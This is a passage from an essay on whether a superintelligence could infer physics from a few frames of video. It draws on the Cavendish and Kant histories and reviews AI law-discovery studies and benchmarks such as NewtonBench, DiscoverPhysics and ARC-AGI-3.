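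Now someone switches the red light on by hand, overriding whatever normally controls it. The green light then comes on 80 per cent of the time if red controls green, but only 50 per cent of the time if green controls red. If red does control green, each trial gives about 0.28 bits of evidence for that hypothesis on average. About 36 trials therefore give ten bits, whereas the recordings could never distinguish the two hypotheses, however clever the viewer.

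Henry Cavendish's experiment of 1797 and 1798 did something similar for gravity. He hung a rod from a thin wire with a small lead ball at each end, and placed two lead balls of about 158 kg each nearby. titotal uses the experiment to show how much special equipment it takes to isolate one force. (The post says that the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree, but its ends moved several millimetres. One fifty-millionth is roughly the ratio of the force to the small balls' weight.) It was equally important that Cavendish chose when to move the large balls from one side of the small ones to the other. He moved them from outside the closed room while watching through a telescope, and the rod swung round each time. He also warmed the large balls to find out how far air currents could move the rod, a check that nobody can make for two apples in a breeze just by watching them.

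Identifying a cause doesn't always require intervention. In 1774 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne found, without moving the mountain, that Schiehallion in Scotland pulls a plumb line sideways by about 6 arcseconds. Timing can show which of two events came first. Correlations among three or more variables sometimes reveal the direction of causation, and the scientists in *That Alien Message* search their grids for patterns of this kind. A superintelligence could probably find natural experiments in old records that everyone else had missed. It could also learn from film of Cavendish at work if it knew that he had decided when to move the balls.

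### Could anyone have corrected Kant in 1786?

When Kant published his laws of mechanics in 1786, surveyors' triangles were far too small to reveal any curvature of space. The effect is larger for starlight passing the Sun, where curved space contributes about 0.87 arcseconds to the bending at the Sun's edge. But the best astronomers of the time could fix a star's position only to about an arcsecond on a good night, and a total eclipse would have given them just a few minutes to measure by eye. Cavendish calculated how much Newton's gravity should bend light, probably around 1784, but didn't publish the result. Someone who had measured the true bending would have found about twice Cavendish's amount, and could have attributed the excess to gas around the Sun.

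Mercury's orbit was a better prospect. When the planet crossed the Sun's face in May 1786, astronomers' tables were wrong about the time by tens of minutes. Timings of earlier crossings went back more than a century, so part of the anomaly was already in the records. But to isolate the anomaly, which is 43 arcseconds per century, astronomers had to subtract the effect of the other planets' pull, which rotates the orbit by about 530 arcseconds per century. Venus is responsible for about 277 of these. Its mass was hard to determine because it has no moon, and a 16 per cent error in that mass would have hidden the anomaly. Even if astronomers had isolated the anomaly, it would have suggested an unseen planet, as it did in 1859.

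Measurements made in 1786 could not have revealed curvature on the largest scales either, because present measurements are consistent with a universe that is flat overall. So no measurement made then could realistically have shown that space is not Euclidean. Of the historical failures, this is the clearest one that more intelligence could not have corrected from the existing data. A superintelligence in Königsberg could have thought of curved space and worked out where to look for it. It might also have brought the answer forward by decades, since chemists already knew that silver salts darken in light, the basis of photography. But it would still have had to build the equipment and photograph an eclipse.

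Eddington's number may also be impossible to derive. In some versions of string theory, constants such as the strength of the electric force differ from one region of the universe to another. If they do, no formula gives the value 137.035999, and any reasoner would have to get its roughly 30 bits by measuring.

### From three frames to the whole archive

titotal ends by conceding that no real system would be nearly as starved of data as a machine with two or three frames, and doubts that its limits will reassure anyone. An AI with the results of all the experiments that physicists have done could have found their laws "way, way faster" than they did. It could not have done so without the experiments.

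A reasoner who already knows the relevant laws can infer much more from a few observations. In early 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi followed the newly discovered asteroid Ceres for about six weeks before it disappeared into the Sun's glare. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss calculated its orbit, essentially from three of Piazzi's observations, and at the end of the year astronomers found Ceres close to where he had predicted. Gauss already knew the laws of Kepler and Newton, so he only had to find the half-dozen numbers that describe one orbit. Astronomers who infer a distant planet from the slight dimming of its star rely on the same sort of knowledge, as titotal pointed out to a reader who cited such inferences as evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

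In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers could accept general relativity before the 1919 eclipse because it already explained Mercury's orbit. (They say the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, but the wait was less than four years from November 1915. It was eight years from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct bending of light.) They add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day with clocks on satellites.

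The satellite clocks show how much the instrument matters. The first caesium clock in orbit went up in 1977 on a test satellite for GPS. Einstein's theory predicted it would run fast by about 4.5 parts in ten billion, an effect about as small as the one in the apple video. Engineers had fitted a correction they could switch on from the ground if the prediction held. They left it off for twenty days, and the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount. Yudkowsky and Soares cite GPS as a case where builders can prepare for both answers instead of waiting for one.

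The test for AI that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in February 2026 also draws on laboratories and archives. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity by itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reported his view at the time that current systems solve only what already exists and do not generate hypotheses of this calibre. By October he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, and 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gave the test's cut-off as 1901 and its target as Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

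A machine with the literature of 1911 would have almost everything that Einstein used, so its failure would suggest a problem with its method or computing power rather than with the data. The earlier cut-off is harsher because it excludes Philipp Lenard's 1902 finding that brighter light does not make electrons leave a metal any faster, which Einstein explained in 1905. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test sets the standard for superintelligence, since hardly any human could pass it. That difficulty makes the test more relevant to the claim about the apple, but passing it would still be little evidence of what a machine could infer from three frames.

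In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that today's large language models could not make the jump to new axioms that Einstein made. On this account, Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce axioms, so he must have relied on abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain the facts. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of formulating them, and that AI needs models that simulate the physical world. The argument treats induction as generalising from the frequency of observed cases, which leaves out the eliminative induction that Norton finds in Einstein's work. The scarcity of new data therefore doesn't show that the jump needs a special faculty, and the jump may be the same search problem that slowed everyone else down.

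Giorgos Evangelopoulos, quoted in NewsNowGR, says that AI systems are impressive at finding a needle once somebody else has built the haystack and told them where to look, but that choosing which haystacks are worth building is still our job. Much of Cavendish's achievement lay in making that kind of choice. A contributor to a discussion on Understanding AI argues that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket very quickly, but someone would still have to build and test it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that engineers already get space probes right with very few trials, by thinking harder beforehand. Engineers can do this largely because the laws that govern a probe are well known.

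Where the laws are unknown, existing records may lack the data needed to find them. Physicists expect the quantum effects of gravity to become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the largest collider. A superintelligence that had read everything might still find an overlooked clue, as Le Verrier did in old timings of Mercury's transits. If there is no such clue, it would be in the same position with quantum gravity as Kant was with the geometry of space, able to list the possibilities but unable to tell which is true.

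## What have AI systems inferred from sparse data so far?

No superintelligence exists to test, but researchers have given existing programs smaller problems of the same kind. When a program finds a law, some of the information comes from the data and some from its builders or its earlier training. A success supports the claim about the apple only to the extent that the information came from the data.

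### Pendulums and a "rigged demo"

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a program that found laws in recordings of springs and pendulums. The hardest case was a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another and the motion is chaotic. The program began with random formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It kept the most successful ones, altered and combined them, and repeated the process many times.

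Schmidt and Lipson had the program look for quantities that stay constant during the motion, as energy does. Some formulas are constant for trivial reasons (sin²x + cos²x is always 1), so a formula also had to predict how the measured variables change relative to one another. After a day or two of computing, the program found a formula for the double pendulum's energy.

Members of LessWrong argued about whether this supported Yudkowsky's claim. One thought that if a simple program could beat people so easily at small problems, a superintelligence was more likely to succeed at large ones. SilasBarta replied that the experimenters had done most of the thinking. They had reduced the video to the positions and velocities of a few parts, chosen heavy pendulums and short recordings so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program what sort of law to look for. He compared this to giving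 a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and being surprised when it finds the last one.

Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky since he mentioned "what I said a Bayesian superintelligence could do", agreed and called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The first member answered that a person with the same numbers would need years to find the conserved quantity by hand. That may be true, but it concerns the speed of the search. The choice of variables largely determined what the program found. It got the geometry of the apparatus from positions alone, and it needed velocities to get the energy. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can search formulas quickly once someone has picked the variables, but very weak evidence that it could pick them out of a video.

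### Orbits without forces

Neural networks can learn from data with much less guidance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. The data were far from sparse. The network's predictions of planets' positions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

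The researchers then tested whether the network had also learned Newton's mechanics. They reasoned that someone who understands gravity needs only a few examples to learn a related task. So they gave the network the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points on orbits in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly.

They repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the forces the network predicted. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, which looks nothing like Newton's law. For a comparison model given the true positions, velocities and masses, the search found Newton's law every time.

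That comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. A record of positions therefore contains little information about the mass, and the force depends on it. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) includes control experiments in which the competing models receive the same velocities and masses. But missing masses probably do not explain the whole failure. Along any one orbit, the force should still point at the star and weaken with the square of the distance, and positions are enough to learn that.

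Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's built-in assumptions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with arbitrary labels, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small errors during training so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. It then predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had. Accurate forces appeared inside the network only when the researchers also limited it to the last two positions:

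| Positions the network can see | How well its internal activity encodes the force | How well it encodes the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is easy to see from the equation of motion. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration to predict the next one, while a network given a hundred can continue the ellipse, which also gives more accurate predictions far ahead.

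For one planet circling one star, Kepler's laws and Newton's law predict the same positions. The small pulls between planets could provide evidence for Newton, but Vafa and colleagues left them out of their simulations because they are so small. The twenty billion items of training data therefore contained practically no evidence for forces over ellipses, and which one the network learned depended on its design. Picking one length of memory out of a hundred takes less than seven bits, a modest hint compared with SilasBarta's 89. But Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need two. Someone who went by accuracy alone would have chosen a hundred, and the network would have learned only Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues also point out that they found the forces inside the network only because they knew what to look for.

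Some experiments come closer to the apple video. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* describes networks that take two images of a simulated scene and predict the third. Each network trains on 200 recordings of 150 images, so although each prediction involves only three images, the training set contains 30,000.

### Altering the laws of physics

Newton's law of gravitation appears thousands of times in language models' training data, so a fair test needs laws that no textbook contains. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam et al., 2025) alters 12 real laws, for instance by changing an exponent, to make 108 false ones. A model chooses inputs, such as two masses and a distance, receives the resulting force, and eventually proposes a formula. In the harder versions, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model is given the system's other equations.

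GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, recovered 75.9 per cent of the laws overall and 40.3 per cent in the hardest setting. Random measurement errors at a noise level of only 0.0001 cut the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini by 12 to 16 per cent. As the noise increased further, its formulas still fit the data about as well, but more of them had the wrong structure. Extra computation, in the form of the ability to run code, raised the score of the weak model GPT-4.1 from 5.8 to 18.9 per cent but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 53.1 to 48.1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that stronger models used the code to refine an early guess instead of looking for a better one.

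These tasks give the model much of the answer in advance. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that the relevant variables are known from the start. A model that has learned the real law can also start from it and look for what was changed, a shortcut Galileo did not have. *PhysGym* (2025) is designed to measure this advantage, using 97 physics problems whose descriptions can be adjusted to reveal more or less about the situation.

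The benchmark result that is closest to inference from sparse data comes from Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*. They combined language models with a program that plans the measurements, and compared this with letting the models experiment freely. On NewtonBench tasks of medium difficulty, with models that could run code, they found:

| | Measurements per attempt | Laws recovered |
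|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, experimenting freely | 22.5 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the planning program | 8.6 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1, experimenting freely | 43.0 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with the planning program | 8.9 | 43.1% |

Nine measurements sounds remarkably few, but it is plenty if the law has a convenient form. Suppose that a quantity y depends on a, b and c through a power law:

y = C × aᵖ × bᵠ × cʳ

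Taking logarithms turns this into a linear equation with four unknowns, the three exponents and log C. Four well-chosen measurements without noise then determine the law. The planning program starts with at least one more measurement than there are inputs, so at least four here, and automatically fits a power law to them. The models that experimented freely did not get this help.

Neither model recovered any law in three of the 12 families. Two of these families were the brightness of polarised light, which normally involves a cosine, and the Bose–Einstein distribution, which normally involves an exponential. One would expect this if the assumption of a power law supplied much of the information. The choice of measurements seems to have mattered less, since GPT-4.1 recovered 11 of 24 laws when the program chose them at random and 10 when it chose inputs for which the current hypotheses predicted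 different results. The experiments had no noise. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) applies NewtonBench to newer models, also without noise.

### Worlds with hidden parts

Physicists often have to discover what exists before they can write an equation for it. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do this in 22 simulated worlds. In some, gravity fades unusually fast or forces change with time, and others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model releases test particles, receives slightly noisy records of their paths, and after several rounds submits a law and an explanation. To pass, it must predict new paths with an error below 10 per cent and explain the world almost perfectly.

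Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent on a single attempt and 36.4 per cent within five. An older Claude model graded the explanations, which could have favoured Opus 4.7, but it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher whenever the models had eight rounds or fewer. Both models ran at their default settings, so these figures may understate what they can do.

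The models usually failed because they experimented too little, as when a model never measured at enough different times to notice that a force was changing. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but gained little understanding after the fourth round. Wiemann and colleagues think that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. They also cite a study of AI agents in eight scientific fields, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of their recorded reasoning. Both models did worst in worlds where the right hypothesis includes a hidden object that nobody has mentioned.

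Other work also finds that prediction is easier than explanation. In *EurekaBench* (2026), which uses problems from real research, the best agents rival human scientists at prediction but fall well short of them in scientific insight. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that agents often fail to choose the best law from their own list of candidates, so they can write down a better theory than the one they accept.

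Two newer designs could make failures easier to interpret. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes not only altered scenes but also a room with ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing, which would expose a model that finds new laws everywhere. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) keeps one law fixed and varies only the observations, so that some are sufficient to identify the law and others provably are not. If a system fails only when the observations are insufficient, the failure is due to the data, a check that can't be run on Descartes or Kant.

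### Models that have never read Einstein

Researchers can also leave the laws unaltered and train a model only on text from before a discovery, as in the test Hassabis proposed. A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of language models for historical research, including one trained only on text up to 1913. That is two years after the cut-off Hassabis first suggested, but still before general relativity was finished. The model is tiny by current standards, so if it failed to find the theory, the reason would most likely be its size.

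A success would also need careful checking. Old books come with modern introductions, and scanned pages sometimes carry the wrong date, so later physics can leak into the training text. The person asking the questions can give away the answer, for example by suggesting that gravity might be related to geometry. And if the model produces 1,024 theories and a physicist picks the right one, the physicist has supplied ten bits of information.

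### From half a per cent to 62.7

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small games that involve no physics. The games are played on a coloured grid and come without instructions, so the system has to act to find out what its moves do and how to win. People can solve all of the games. By the foundation's figures, the best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

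The September figure of 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and is the one the foundation uses for comparison with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The gap shows how much the harness can add to a score when the model and the games stay the same.

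A rise this fast is strong evidence that such systems can do more than repeat rules they have already seen. It is weaker evidence about physics, because people designed the games to be solvable. Every rule has effects large enough to see on the grid, a player can try an action and watch the result, and a person can work out the whole game in a short session. Physical laws may not be discoverable in this way. In the apple video, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by less than the width of an atom, and the viewer cannot touch anything. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) discusses ARC-AGI-3 and NewtonBench as related tests but evaluates its own system on how well it forecasts the results of experiments it has not seen.

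### Is discovery a kind of compression?

Zahavy, who argues in a position paper that language models cannot make Einstein's jump to new axioms, also criticizes a theory of discovery championed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In that theory, discovering a law means finding a shorter program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy objects that Newton's theory already reproduced almost everything known about gravity, so a machine that compressed data would have had almost no error left to reduce. To explain Mercury's orbit, the machine might well have added an unseen planet, which takes less space to describe than a new geometry.

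Jefferys and Berger's comparison partly supports him. They found that Mercury's orbit favoured general relativity by nearly five bits, which is too few to describe curved spacetime.

The best reply is that a machine should compress all of physics together. In 1907 physicists needed one account of space and time for electromagnetism and another for gravity, plus a separate rule that all bodies fall at the same rate. A theory that removes this duplication can shorten the whole description even if it predicts the planets' motions no better. Zahavy anticipates this reply and answers that such simplicity is usually visible only in hindsight. Einstein abandoned equations and used unfamiliar mathematics along the way, so his description of nature grew more complicated before it became simpler.

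This is a good objection to any search that accepts only immediate improvements, as neural network training largely does. But the principle of choosing the shortest description applies to finished theories, so the drafts can be any length. The difficulty Zahavy describes is therefore the amount of computation the search requires, and more data would not necessarily remove that difficulty. He also grants that a current system could plausibly notice the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's idea of time, and could find a faulty assumption by testing combinations of axioms. The jump is then needed only to propose new axioms. Language models already propose unfamiliar laws in simulated worlds, though they do this worst when something is hidden.

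Zahavy also cites Vafa and colleagues as evidence that systems like these learn shortcuts when they lack the right built-in assumptions. Liu and colleagues have since shown that the missing assumption can be small, but they took the assumption they supplied from Newton's physics.
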